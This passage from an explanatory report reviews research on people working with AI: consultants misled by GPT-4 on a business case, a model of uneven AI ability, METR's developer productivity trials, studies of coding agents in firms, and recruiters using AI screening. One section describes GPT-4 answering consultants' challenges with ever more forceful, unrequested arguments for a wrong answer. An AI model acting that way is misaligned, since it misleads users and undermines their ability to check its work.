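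The researchers did not ask AI users to answer the same case unaided, so they could not tell which mistakes came from over-reliance. But random assignment made the groups comparable, and on balance about one AI user in five gave a wrong answer to a case they would have solved alone.

### Why the wrong answer persuaded

Graders who did not know the right recommendation scored each memo for clarity, persuasiveness and coherence. Memos written with GPT-4 scored higher whether or not the recommendation was right. Among consultants without AI, memos with the right recommendation averaged about 6.0 and those with a wrong one 5.3. GPT-4 raised the scores of wrong memos by roughly 1.4 to 1.8 points, to about 7. A manager who judged these memos by how well they argued would therefore have tended to prefer a wrong memo written with AI to a right one written without it. The estimate is rough because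 only 20 of the unaided consultants got the case wrong.

Many of the consultants told BCG's researchers that they, too, found GPT-4's reasons very convincing. Candelon and colleagues point out that GPT-4 wrote those reasons after giving its recommendation, so they were poor evidence of how it had reached the recommendation.

Asking GPT-4 to defend its answer was also an unreliable check. Walsh, in *How generative AI 'persuasion bombs' users*, describes a study of 72 BCG consultants who tried to validate its output on a problem-solving task. The harder they pushed back, the more forcefully its replies argued for the original answer. Some replies included large amounts of data and analysis that the consultants had not requested, according to MIT Sloan Management Review's *Validating LLM Output?*. A check has to use evidence from outside the conversation, such as the interview notes the consultants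 already had.

### Brief training did not help

Consultants who received the overview did 10.6 percentage points worse on the business case than those who had only GPT-4 (*p* = 0.08). The data are compatible with anything from a loss of about 23 points to a gain of about 1, so the overview may have done no harm, but it is very unlikely to have helped much.

This is surprising because the training for consultants about to work on the business case included an example of GPT-4 failing at reasoning and a warning against relying on it heavily for such problems. The course took about 30 minutes and included instruction, a demonstration and practice. Candelon and colleagues suggest that it made people overconfident in their ability to use the tool. The times in the table fit this explanation, since the trained group finished about five minutes sooner than the other AI group.

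On the product assignment, by contrast, the overview produced a small but significant improvement in quality. It seems to have taught consultants to get more out of GPT-4 without helping them notice when its answer was wrong. A general warning can make people trust the AI less on a whole class of problems, but they still have to find the detail the AI missed in the particular problem they are working on.

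### What one chosen case can show

One case is enough to show that skilled people can do worse with AI on a problem from their own field that most of them can solve unaided. Lack of ability can't explain the result, since 84.5% of the unaided group succeeded. A reward for speed can't explain it either.

The case can't show how often this happens, because the researchers deliberately chose an assignment that GPT-4 failed on. A random sample of BCG's work would presumably have given a smaller loss, or a gain. Averaging the 32% gain and the 19-point fall wouldn't show whether GPT-4 was good for the firm either, without knowing how much of the firm's work resembles each assignment. The participants were also early in their careers, and more experienced managers might have caught the error more often.

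The evidence for a jagged frontier is also limited. The researchers designed the two assignments to be similarly complex, but they differ in more than how well GPT-4 can do them. The first has many open-ended tasks that graders score on a scale, while the second has a single right answer. AI helped consultants on the first and hurt them on the second. The experiment gives less direct evidence that consultants could not have predicted this, because it did not measure how accurate they expected GPT-4 to be on each. The researchers' preregistration, the plan they filed in advance, did not mention a jagged frontier.

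### How consultants divided the work

Some consultants avoided the mistake, and the records of their conversations with GPT-4 offer a clue to how they did it. In *Are you a cyborg, a centaur, or a self-automator?*, Candelon, Kellogg and colleagues (2026) analysed nearly 5,000 interactions by 244 consultants in the two AI groups on the business case and distinguished three styles of work.

"Cyborgs", 60% of the consultants, used GPT-4 at every stage, breaking the problem into steps, questioning the output and asking for revisions. "Centaurs", 14%, did the analysis themselves and asked GPT-4 for specific help. *The Three Ways Professionals Work with AI*, from the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard, gives the example of a consultant who asked how to calculate a market's growth rate and then did the calculation in Excel. "Self-automators", 27%, pasted in the material, asked for the answer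 and changed little or nothing. Among the self-automators, 44% submitted GPT-4's output without any edits.

Centaurs recommended the right brand most often. Cyborgs wrote equally persuasive memos but were less accurate, and some accepted a wrong answer after asking GPT-4 to check its own work. A cyborg may therefore work closely with the AI without judging its answers independently, for example by spending an hour refining an analysis that started from the wrong brand.

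These results don't show that a firm could raise accuracy by telling everyone to work like a centaur, because the consultants chose their own styles and only about 34 of them were centaurs. Someone who had already spotted the important detail in the interviews had less reason to hand over the analysis, so being right may have led to the centaur style as well as the other way round. The share of self-automators is also likely to differ elsewhere. In *3 ways to use AI*, Hila Lifshitz, one of the researchers, told Walsh that self-automation is much more common in many organisations than in a motivated group who knew that researchers were watching.

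### Average quality and local quality

A consultant may know that GPT-4 is generally good without knowing whether it is good at a particular task. Gans (2026) works out the consequences mathematically in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, which represents tasks as points along a line, with similar tasks close together. The AI has the right answer at scattered points and estimates the answers in between from the nearest known point on each side. Its estimates are good near a known point and worst in the middle of a long gap.

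Gans compares this to a bridge. The known points are pylons, and the gaps are the spans between them. Suppose spans of 2 metres alternate with spans of 8 metres. An engineer who counts each span once gets an average of 5 metres. But someone walking across covers only 20% of the distance on short spans and 80% on long ones, so the average span under their feet is

0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 metres.

Statisticians call this the inspection paradox. If the walker can accept an average of at most 6 metres, the engineer's figure makes the bridge look safe when it isn't. Similarly, a benchmark that gives every area of knowledge equal weight understates the errors users meet if most of their tasks fall in the AI's large gaps. The discrepancy would disappear if the benchmark's designers drew a random sample of users' actual tasks.

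To work out when the AI is worth using, the model needs a measure of its error. Gans assumes that the right answer drifts randomly from one task to the next, following a process called Brownian motion. The expected squared error at distance *d* into a gap of length *X* is then

σ² = *d*(*X* − *d*)/*X*.

This is zero at both ends of the gap and largest in the middle, and it averages *X*/6 over the gap. Using the AI on a task is worth 1 − σ²/*q*, and not using it is worth 0. Here *q* is the largest error at which the AI is still worth using, so it is small when mistakes do serious harm.

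A blind user can't see σ², so they must use the AI either for every task or for none. Using it for every task is worthwhile only if the average error is no greater than *q*. On the bridge, the average error is 6.8/6, or about 1.13. If *q* is 1, which corresponds to the 6-metre limit, the value of blind use is 1 − 1.13 = −0.13 per task, and the user is better off without the AI.

An informed user can do better with the same AI:

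| What the user knows | Where they use the AI | Average value per task |
|---|---|---|
| Only the average error | Nowhere | 0 |
| The length of each span | On the 2-metre spans | 0.13 |
| The error at every point | On the 2-metre spans and within 1.17 metres of each end of the 8-metre spans | 0.24 |

The middle figure follows from the formula. On short spans the error averages 2/6, so the AI is worth about 0.67 per task. Short spans make up 20% of all tasks, and 20% of 0.67 is 0.13. A user who knows the error at every point gains more because even a long span is safe close to a pylon.

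The argument doesn't depend on these numbers. If using the AI on a given task is worth *U*, the informed user uses it when *U* is positive and otherwise gets 0, so they receive the larger of *U* and 0. On average, they therefore do at least as well as someone who always uses the AI or someone who never does. Their average is positive as long as the AI is worth using on some tasks, and in Gans's model it is always worth using on tasks close enough to a known point. An AI that is too unreliable to use for everything can therefore still be valuable to someone who knows where it works.

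### What better models change

When the known points lie at random along the line with density λ, the average gap is 1/λ, but the average task falls in a gap of length 2/λ. The average error is one-sixth of that length, or 1/(3λ), so blind use is worthwhile only if *q* is at least 1/(3λ).

A larger or better-trained model has a higher λ. Doubling the number of pylons on the bridge turns the spans into 1 and 4 metres. The average span halves to 2.5 metres and the walker's average halves to 3.4, so the ratio between them is unchanged. If *q* is still 1, blind use is now worth 0.43 per task, and a map of the weak spots adds nothing because no point on the bridge has an error above 1. But if users respond to the better model by giving it work where mistakes do twice as much harm, *q* also halves, every value in the table returns to what it was, and the map is useful again.

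The ratio is constant because the model assumes that improvement adds known points evenly across the whole line. A developer who filled the longest gaps first would make the AI more even as well as better. The model also assumes that working without the AI gives equally good results on every task, although people's own skill varies too. This basic version leaves out workers who delegate to save effort.

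Users have to learn which tasks the AI can do, and Gans shows that this is slow when tasks differ in many ways, because each trial is informative only about similar tasks. Users must also decide how much a single failure implies about other work. The BCG consultants had an hour and one case in which to learn this.

### How uneven the best models remain

Models have improved greatly since 2023. In 2026, AI systems helped produce computer-checked proofs about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow and the generalised Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers. Where GPT-4's frontier lay is therefore only of historical interest. Dell'Acqua and colleagues note that a new model may bring any given task inside the frontier.

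AI ability is still uneven, however. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that are easy for people, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four close variants. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but averaged 85.8% when they had to answer every variant in a family correctly on every try.

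The second figure shows that errors cluster. If a model with 97% accuracy made its errors at random, it would answer all four variants correctly on four tries each (16 answers) in only about 61% of families. The actual share is much higher because the models are dependable on most families and fail repeatedly on a few. Users can learn to avoid errors that cluster, and part of the pattern is easy to describe, since 73% of the wrong answers involved visual perception. More reasoning time helped models far less on these questions than on text.

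Like the BCG case, these questions do not show how often AI fails in ordinary work. Kelly and colleagues built the exam from questions that at least one of five models had already got wrong, and they looked for failures that would seem absurd. These failures are also easier for people to notice than GPT-4's, which matters for dividing work. A person can count the mugs in the picture at a glance, whereas the consultants had to read the interviews closely to see that anything was wrong.

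Many models share some weaknesses. On *HumanSightBench* (2026), a test of visual perception, the models' accuracy at counting ranges from 4.6% to 27.5%. In an earlier round, all eight models got the same 16% of the questions wrong on all three attempts. Other weaknesses are particular to one model. OpenAI's recent GPT-6 Astra does worse than the Chinese model Qwen 3.8 Max at perceiving colour, and no model leads on every ability. A user who switches models therefore can't assume that the new one has exactly the same strengths and weaknesses.

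Asking a model where it is weak is not yet a good substitute for testing it. *Do Vision-Language Models Know Their Own Visual Weaknesses?* (2026) tested whether models that accept images could predict their own scores on different kinds of visual question. In the main test, their predictions correctly identified which of two kinds of question was harder for the model in 52% of pairs, close to chance. The average scores of other models did so in 94%.

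## Programmers estimating how much AI speeds them up

In early 2025 METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, timed 16 experienced programmers on 246 tasks from their own work. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports that AI slowed these programmers down while they believed it was speeding them up. This happened even though programmers can use AI every day on code they know well, which gives them more chances to judge its usefulness than consultants with a single case to go on.

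The AI models in the trial are long out of date, so the programmers' mistaken belief about their speed is of more lasting interest than the slowdown itself.

### A coin flip for each task

The developers maintained large open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and propose changes to. On average, they had worked on their project for five years and it contained over a million lines of code. Each developer listed real tasks that the project needed, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature, most of them taking up to two hours. They forecast how long each task would take with and without AI, and a simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI on it. When AI was allowed, they could use any tool or none. Most used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, running Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. METR paid them $150 an hour, so they had no financial reason to rush.

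The table converts the average forecasts and the measured effect to a task that takes 100 minutes without AI.

| | Minutes with AI |
|---|---|
| Forecast by economists | 61 |
| Forecast by machine-learning experts | 62 |
| Developers' forecast beforehand | 76 |
| Developers' estimate afterwards | 80 |
| Measured | 119 |

The 95% confidence interval for the slowdown runs from 2% to 39%, so its size is uncertain, but the developers clearly misjudged AI's effect. Even with a 2% slowdown, a task that takes 100 minutes without AI would have taken 102 minutes with it, and the developers thought it had taken 80.

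### Where the time went

The researchers labelled what the developers were doing in screen recordings, at intervals of about ten seconds. When developers could use AI, they spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and a larger share writing prompts, waiting for the AI and reviewing its output. Their screens were also idle somewhat more often. Reviewing and cleaning up AI output took about 9% of their time on these tasks, and waiting took about 4%.

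The developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and a rejected suggestion could waste a lot of time. One developer spent at least an hour trying to solve a problem with AI, then threw the changes away and solved it by hand.

Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations for the slowdown and found evidence for five. Developers were too optimistic about AI, so they used it where it didn't help, and its unreliability meant that this wasted time. The projects were also large and complex, which developers said made the AI perform worse. AI had less to add because the developers were already experts, and the slowdown was greater on the kinds of task they knew best. By contrast, one developer who had never used Git hooks, which are scripts that run automatically when someone saves a change, thought AI had saved three hours.

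The fifth explanation is contextual information, which also gave radiologists an advantage over the image classifier. A maintainer may know that an odd-looking line of code has to stay because some old data depends on it. The AI lacked such information, and developers found it hard to put into a prompt.

The researchers found evidence against six explanations for the slowdown, including outdated models, cheating and an unfamiliar editor. Developers who used similar editors with and without AI were still 24% slower with AI. Measuring time by the length of the recordings, rather than by developers' own timekeeping, gave almost the same slowdown on the same tasks.

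The evidence on the other ten, including practice, was unclear. The only developer thought to have more than 50 hours' experience with Cursor appeared to be about 25% faster with AI, which suggested that skill with the tool might reverse the result. After publication, a second developer reported over 100 hours' experience, and adding that developer's tasks to the group brought its estimated speed-up down to roughly zero. All the comparisons between subgroups are tentative because there were so few developers.

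### Why being free to choose did not help

If developers know how AI will affect each task and want to finish quickly, being allowed to use it can't slow them down, because they will skip it whenever it doesn't help. The METR developers were free to skip AI, but in the recordings of tasks where it was allowed, they worked without it only 16% of the time.

Some developers may have accepted slower work because it was easier. After the study, 69% kept using Cursor, and a few said that working with AI took less effort. But a preference for easier work doesn't explain why they thought they had been 20% faster. They couldn't correct this belief through ordinary experience, because a developer who finishes a task in 119 minutes with AI never finds out that it would have taken 100 without it.

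The developers' forecasts of how long tasks would take were informative, with correlations of about 0.6 with the actual times. They also had some idea of which tasks suited AI, though they used it on too many. The larger the saving they forecast, the smaller the slowdown, and there was no slowdown on tasks where they expected AI to save at least a third of the time.

Developers forecast 76 minutes for a task that took 119 with AI, so the true time was 1.57 times the forecast. If the same factor applied to every task, AI would break even on a task that takes 100 minutes without it only when the developer forecast 64 minutes, a saving of 36%. This rough estimate is close to the one-third forecast saving at which the slowdown disappeared in the data. On that assumption, a developer who used AI whenever they expected any saving would have lost time on every task with a forecast saving below 36%.

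Timing a random selection of tasks with and without AI would reveal such an error, but it would take many tasks. METR's confidence interval was still 37 percentage points wide after 246 tasks.

### Earlier experiments in companies

By contrast, Cui, Demirer and colleagues found gains from earlier coding assistants in three field experiments at companies. Among the 4,867 developers studied, those with an AI assistant completed about 26% more tasks. According to *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* (2026), the gains were larger for developers who had joined their company recently. Experiments of this period tested tools that completed code or answered questions, not agents, which can edit files, run programs and fix their own errors over many steps.

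The two sets of results are compatible. A newcomer to a company's code has more to gain from an assistant than someone who has maintained the same project for five years. The measures also differ. Cui and colleagues counted pull requests, proposed changes that a colleague usually reviews before merging. That number can rise because developers split the same work into smaller pieces. METR avoided this problem by having developers define each task before they knew whether they could use AI on it.

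### The follow-up and the missing tasks

In August 2025, as agents such as Claude Code and Codex were spreading among open-source developers, METR began a second experiment, which covered 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. In *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) explained why it had not reliably measured how much AI speeds developers up. For the ten developers who returned from the first trial, AI reduced the time per task by an estimated 18%, with a confidence interval from a 38% reduction to a 9% increase. For the 47 new developers, who worked on a wider range of projects, the estimated reduction was 4%, with an interval from a 15% reduction to a 9% increase.

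Both intervals include zero, but METR (2026) was more concerned about the developers and tasks missing from the data. More developers than before refused to do half their work without AI, so the most enthusiastic users did not take part. Among those who did, 30% to 50% said they had kept some tasks out of the study because they did not want to risk doing them by hand. One avoided any task that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 hours without it. METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which probably made people less willing to accept the restriction.

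Suppose a developer has ten tasks, each of which takes 100 minutes by hand. AI cuts six of them to 95 minutes and the other four to 40. This reduces the total from 1,000 minutes to 730, a saving of 27%.

| Tasks the developer submits | Minutes by hand | Minutes with AI | Measured saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten | 1,000 | 730 | 27% |
| All but two of the high-gain tasks | 800 | 650 | 19% |
| Only the six low-gain tasks | 600 | 570 | 5% |

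The coin flip can't correct this bias, because it happens after the developer has chosen what to submit. A larger sample can't correct it either, because it would only make the estimate of the 5% more precise.

Other problems arose after the coin flip. Some developers were less likely to finish tasks they had to do without AI, and one finished none of them. If they abandoned the slowest tasks, working without AI would look faster than it was. Others worked on something else while an agent ran and could not say how long the first task had taken.

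METR concluded that AI had probably sped developers up more by early 2026 than a year before, but that its data were very weak evidence of how much. In *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, the blogger TFD (2026) tried to estimate the bias from missing tasks and developers. The published data showed an overall time saving of 6%, with 12% on tasks where developers had forecast that AI would save at least an hour and 5% on the rest. TFD got a figure of 20% by assuming that half the tasks and developers were missing and that their gains were similar to the highest in the data. That figure depends almost entirely on the assumption, since nobody timed the missing tasks. Developers' forecasts can't replace those timings, because in the first trial they were a fair guide to which tasks gained most from AI but a very poor guide to how much.

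### Faster work and more valuable work

People's own estimates have kept rising. Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers and academics. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. When METR asked how much more valuable their work had become, the median answer was between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the question's wording.

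A programmer can honestly give two different estimates of how much AI speeds them up. Suppose a programmer spends six hours of an eight-hour day on usual work, which AI doesn't speed up, and two hours using AI to build a dashboard that would have taken 18 hours by hand. The day's output would have taken 24 hours without AI, so by that measure the programmer is three times as fast. But without AI, the programmer wouldn't have built the dashboard. If it is worth as much as four hours of usual work, the day produced the equivalent of ten hours' work instead of eight, a gain of only 25%.

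Even the more modest figures may be too high. METR's own staff, who knew about the first trial, reported the smallest gains in value of any group. Seven respondents put the gain at tenfold or more on at least two questions. METR could inspect the public work of two of them, and judged that both had overstated their gains. Respondents also recalled a gain of 1.3 times for March 2025, when the developers in METR's first trial were working more slowly with AI than without it. The two groups were different people doing different work, so the respondents may be right, but the developers in the trial had been just as sure that AI was speeding them up.

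Estimates based on records of people's work with agents can have the same weakness. METR (2026) had a language model estimate how long the tasks in 5,305 Claude Code transcripts from seven of its staff would have taken without AI. The estimates implied that AI cut the time needed by a factor of 1.5 to 13. METR treated these figures as a soft upper limit because people choose different tasks when they have an agent.

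### Output in companies that use agents

Company records can be used to measure developers' output without relying on their beliefs about AI. Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva (2026), in *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents*, studied Microsoft's introduction of Claude Code and GitHub Copilot CLI between January and April 2026. They used the output of engineers who never tried either agent to predict what early adopters would have produced without one. The adopters merged about 24% more pull requests than predicted (interval 14.5% to 33.7%). The gain was still 20% in March and April, so initial enthusiasm for a new tool doesn't seem to explain it. Most engineers at Microsoft already had access to older AI assistants, so the 24% measures what agents added to those.

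The engineers chose whether to adopt an agent, so adopters may have differed from the others in ways that the prediction missed. As a check, the researchers repeated the analysis with an invented start date in October 2025 and found no effect, as expected. They also found that engineers merged 50% more pull requests in weeks when they used an agent on at least five days than in weeks without one. That comparison is less reliable, because the engineers may have had easier work in the weeks when they used an agent more. The researchers work for Microsoft, which owns GitHub, the maker of one of the two tools.

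A merged pull request is only an intermediate product. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, followed work at 718 firms from the first line of code to the finished feature. After firms adopted agents, their developers wrote 30% more lines of code and submitted 23% more pull requests. The number of completed work items rose only slightly, and the data rule out an increase of more than 12%. Code review accounted for much of the gap. Reviews took longer, and reviewers left more comments and sent more changes back. A developer who judges an agent by how quickly it produces code will therefore overestimate how much it helps the firm, because colleagues' extra review time offsets some of the time saved.

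Awan (2026), in *Does Working with AI Agents Change How Developers Code, Test, and Review?*, compared 669 developers before and after they began working with agents on shared code repositories. Their reviews became faster and more permissive, but reviews in repositories without agents changed in the same way, so agents were probably not the cause.

The largest figure comes from Anthropic, whose staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. In a note for METR, Kwa (2026) points out that this doesn't mean eight times as much research, because coding is only part of the job. Kwa estimates that coding agents alone have more than doubled an Anthropic researcher's output, assuming a line of code is worth as much as before. Others at METR disagree with the analysis.

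### Newer experiments

By late 2026 few developers would agree to work without AI, so METR tried a design that let everyone use it. In *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot published in November, all participants tried to speed up the same program for training an AI model. METR randomly gave them one of two Anthropic models, Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours of active work to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

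METR set the task, so participants couldn't withhold tasks. But the result compares one model with another, so it doesn't show how much either speeds people up compared with working alone. A single optimisation task is also weak evidence about the rest of a programmer's work.

Studies can also randomise people instead of tasks. In Anthropic's *Can coding agents accelerate social science?* (2026), researchers recruited social scientists who did not yet use coding agents and gave Claude Code to 400 of them, chosen at random. After six months, this group had started 14% more empirical projects than the control group but had not submitted or posted more papers. Six months is a short time to produce a research paper, so the extra projects may still lead to some. So far, the result resembles Chen and Stratton's in that people started more work but did not clearly finish more.

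### How developers decide what to hand over

Output figures don't show whether developers give agents the right tasks. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, asked 203 developers how much autonomy they gave agents in different activities. The answers varied much more between developers than between activities. If agents are better at some activities than others, a good division of work should vary by activity too. The survey therefore suggests that developers rely more on a general level of trust than on the agent's particular strengths. It can't prove this, because two developers who work the same way may rate themselves differently on a five-point scale.

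Wu and colleagues cite a survey in which 448 Microsoft developers would accept less AI autonomy on tasks where they were responsible for the outcome, and more on demanding tasks. Handing over demanding tasks can be a mistake, as it was in the 100-case example, where the AI was worse than the person on unusual cases. In METR's first trial, handing over demanding tasks might have helped, because AI did the most harm on tasks the developers knew well. How difficult a task feels is a poor guide to whether to hand it over, unless the developer also knows how well the agent does on tasks of that kind.

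Some of the division of work between developers and AI has nothing to do with ability. In *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent*, Ververs, Dadkhah and Prechelt (2026) analysed 2025 writings by four prominent early adopters and then surveyed developers in 2026. The early adopters decided what the software was for and how to structure it before giving an agent any work. A year later, agents took part in many more steps, but people still held themselves accountable for the result. Some developers also kept or shared certain steps purely out of personal preference.

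Risk also affects what people will let an agent do. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 practitioners and surveyed 115 about agents asking permission to act. Participants were fairly comfortable with limited, low-risk actions that fitted the task, and much more reluctant to let an agent delete things or read sensitive data. But in Wu and colleagues' survey, 61% of the developers who carefully reviewed most or all of an agent's code often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. Many also found supervision mentally demanding, even though agents had lightened their workload. How much delegation is worthwhile therefore depends partly on how much effort checking takes and on the tools for supervising several agents.

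When Wu and colleagues asked what would persuade developers to give agents more autonomy, most wanted reliable work. But more than half of the responses also called for agents whose actions developers could limit, observe or undo. This fits Bansal and colleagues' allocation rule, under which the accuracy an AI needs depends partly on how much harm a mistake would do. If a developer can undo an agent's mistake in a minute, it makes sense to delegate tasks that the agent gets wrong fairly often.

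## Recruiters screening applicants with AI

A recruiter who wrongly rejects an applicant usually never finds out, so experience teaches recruiters little about their own accuracy or an AI's. Dell'Acqua, later the first author of the consultant study, asked in a 2022 working paper, *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, whether recruiters also pay less attention when the AI's advice gets better.

According to the theory of effort crowding-out, people put in less effort because the AI has already given an answer. If this effect is strong enough, switching to a better AI could make a firm's decisions worse.

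### How a better AI could give a worse result

In Dell'Acqua's model, an applicant is either suitable or unsuitable, and the AI gives each one a score *s* between 0 and 1. A number *a* measures the AI's precision. At *a* = 1 the scores are pure noise. As *a* grows, suitable applicants' scores bunch near 1 and unsuitable applicants' scores bunch near 0. If half of all applicants are suitable, a recruiter who sees the score and applies Bayes' rule arrives at a probability *P* of suitability given by

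*P*/(1 − *P*) = [*s*/(1 − *s*)]ᵃ⁻¹.

The recruiter can then go along with the AI or study the application. Going along with the AI takes no effort and gives the right decision with probability *P* or 1 − *P*, whichever is larger. Studying the application takes effort *C* and, by assumption, always gives the right decision, so it is worth 1 − *C*. Studying is therefore worthwhile only when *P* is between *C* and 1 − *C*. A more precise AI moves *P* towards 0 or 1, so fewer applications fall within that range, and the recruiter stops studying some on which the AI is still occasionally wrong.

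The table works this out for *C* = 0.1.

| AI alone gets right | Applications the recruiter studies | Joint accuracy | Joint accuracy minus cost of effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100% | 100% | 0.90 |
| 75% | 80% | 99.0% | 0.91 |
| 87.5% | 41% | 98.4% | 0.94 |
| 96.9% | 10% | 99.3% | 0.98 |

When the AI improves from 75% to 87.5%, joint accuracy falls, and it recovers only when the AI is good enough to need little checking. The recruiter in the model knows exactly how good the AI is, so this loss doesn't depend on a mistaken belief.

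The values in the last column increase from top to bottom because the effort the recruiter saves is worth more to them than the accuracy they lose. A better AI therefore makes a firm worse off only if the firm cares more about accuracy than the recruiter does. In the model, such a firm could restore the recruiter's effort by paying them more for correct decisions.

The model assumes that a recruiter who makes an effort always gets the right answer, which exaggerates what a recruiter can add. Dell'Acqua notes that the same tension exists if effort only improves accuracy. But the recruiter's own study must still add something to the AI's advice, or there is no loss in skipping it. The assumption also leads to the model's second theorem, that recruiters who underrate the AI make decisions at least as good as those who rate it correctly, because they study more applications and, in the model,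 studying never leads to a wrong decision. In practice, a recruiter who underrates a good AI may study an application and then wrongly overrule the AI.

### 181 recruiters and 44 applications

Dell'Acqua hired 181 freelance recruiters, each with at least a year's experience, to review 44 applications for a software engineering job and pick out the applicants who were good at maths. The applications came from the records of the OECD's international survey of adult skills, which included a maths test. Dell'Acqua therefore knew whether each applicant was good at maths, including those a recruiter would reject.

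Recruiters were randomly assigned to work with no AI or with one that was right about 75% of the time, about 85% of the time, or always. Software engineers had written the two imperfect algorithms for an earlier experiment. Recruiters read in the instructions how accurate their AI was. They first assessed 4 applications alone and 8 with the AI, and learned after each one whether they had been right. They then assessed 32 without feedback, which provided the main results. More accurate recruiters earned a larger bonus, up to $20.

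The figures below add each estimated effect to the average for recruiters without AI. They leave out 19 recruiters who failed an attention check.

| | No AI | 75% AI | 85% AI | Perfect AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions right | 72.3% | 75.4% | 74.4% | 84.8% |
| Accuracy weighted by confidence (1–10) | 7.08 | 7.37 | 7.16 | 7.84 |
| Seconds per application | 20.2 | 30.2 | 18.8 | 18.8 |
| Decisions that matched the AI's advice | – | 53% | 74% | 85% |

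The paper's headline result is that recruiters did better with the 75% AI than with the 85% AI. This result rests on the confidence-weighted measure, where the difference is borderline significant (*p* = 0.06, or 0.05 with more control variables). The share of right decisions differed by one percentage point, which could easily be chance (*p* = 0.52).

The difference in time is much clearer. Recruiters with the 75% AI spent about 11 seconds longer on each application than those with the 85% AI, although they did not open significantly more sections of it. Recruiters with the 85% AI were only 1.4 seconds faster than those with no AI, which is within sampling error. So the weaker AI slowed recruiters down, and the better one did not make them detectably less attentive than usual. The model does not predict this slowdown, because it assumes useful advice never increases effort. Perhaps recruiters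 with the weaker AI spent the extra time trying to reconcile its advice with their own reading.

Dell'Acqua attributes the result to experienced recruiters, who made up 72% of the sample. For them, the 75% AI raised the share of correct decisions by 3.1 points and the 85% AI by 1.0. For less experienced recruiters, the gains were 0.4 and 2.5 points. Experienced recruiters also gained less from the perfect AI (10.9 points against 16.8), which fits the idea that they trust their own judgement more. But the standard errors on these subgroup estimates are about 2 to 4 points, too large to establish that experience made the difference.

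### Was inattention a loss?

In the blog post *Human-AI collaboration*, Collins (2024) compared the recruiters with the AI working alone. The 85% AI would have beaten the recruiters who used it by more than ten points, and the 75% AI would have roughly matched those who used it. Collins concluded that firms should take recruiters off simple prediction tasks like this one.

Recruiters whose AI was 85% accurate went against its advice on 26 of every 100 applications and got 10.6 fewer right than if they had approved every recommendation without reading anything. Each time they went against it, they either corrected a mistake or replaced a right answer with a wrong one, so they must have corrected about 8 mistakes and made about 18 new ones. Recruiters with the perfect AI had read that it was right more than 99% of the time, but they still overruled it on 15% of applications and were wrong each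 time.

The same calculation implies that recruiters corrected about 24 of every 25 mistakes the 75% AI made, which is hard to believe of people who get 72% right on their own. The published rates may therefore be less exact than they look, but the comparison with the 85% AI working alone doesn't depend on those rates.

Dell'Acqua estimates that following the AI more often lowered confidence-weighted accuracy. The estimate compares recruiters who had the 85% AI with those who had the 75% AI, and assumes that the choice of AI affected accuracy only through how often recruiters followed it. That assumption is doubtful because the two groups also received different recommendations and spent different amounts of time on them.

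Collins's argument is convincing for this task, but it doesn't refute the theory. The recruiters had little contextual information that could help them beat the AI, because the right answer was a score on a maths test. A recruiter who knows the team or can call a former employer might contribute enough that their inattention would make hiring decisions worse. But even if a firm has to keep the recruiter, the experiment gives it little reason to choose a worse AI, since getting recruiters to overrule the 85% AI less often would have improved results far more.

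Collins also doubts that the AI's accuracy caused the difference between the two groups. The instructions described the better AI as performing "very well" with "a few" mistakes and the weaker one as performing "well" with "some", so recruiters may have been reacting to this wording. They could hardly have learned more from the eight practice applications with AI, where an AI with 85% accuracy is right 6.8 times on average and one with 75% accuracy is right 6 times. Collins expects the effect on time to be more reliable than the effect on accuracy. Fact-checking experiments that measured effort crowding-out directly are better evidence of it.

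### An AI interviewer and a human decision

Jabarian and Henkel tested an arrangement in which an AI interviews applicants but gives no recommendation. Their partner, PSG Global Solutions, recruits customer-service workers in the Philippines for large American and European companies. Between March and June 2025, the firm received 70,884 applications and randomly assigned the 67,056 eligible ones to an interview with a recruiter, an interview with an AI voice agent, or a choice between the two. Applicants then took a test of English and reasoning. In every group, a recruiter reviewed the interview and the test results and decided whether to offer a job.

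The AI asked questions from the same guide the recruiters used and could follow up on answers. It told applicants that it was an AI and that a person would make the decision.

| Per 100 applicants | Recruiter interviews | AI interviews | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Received an offer | 8.70 | 9.73 | +12% |
| Started the job | 5.63 | 6.62 | +18% |
| Still employed after a month | 4.62 | 5.42 | +17% |

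These gains are statistically clear but small in absolute terms, at about one extra offer per 100 applicants. They are calculated across everyone assigned to each group, including applicants whose AI interviews ended because they did not want to talk to an AI (about 5% of AI interviews) or because the system failed (7%).

In both groups, about 82% of those who started work were still there after a month, so the 17% gain in retention comes from more people starting, not from people staying longer. The similar rates also suggest that recruiters did not make more offers by lowering their standards, since one would then expect more of the new workers to drop out. In the 2026 version of the paper, Jabarian and Henkel report no decline in the productivity of the workers hired.

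### What the recruiters expected

After the experiment, the firm asked its recruiters to predict the results. 15% expected the AI interviews to lead to more offers, while 36% expected fewer. 13% expected retention to improve, and 48% expected it to decline. 61% expected the AI to conduct worse interviews.

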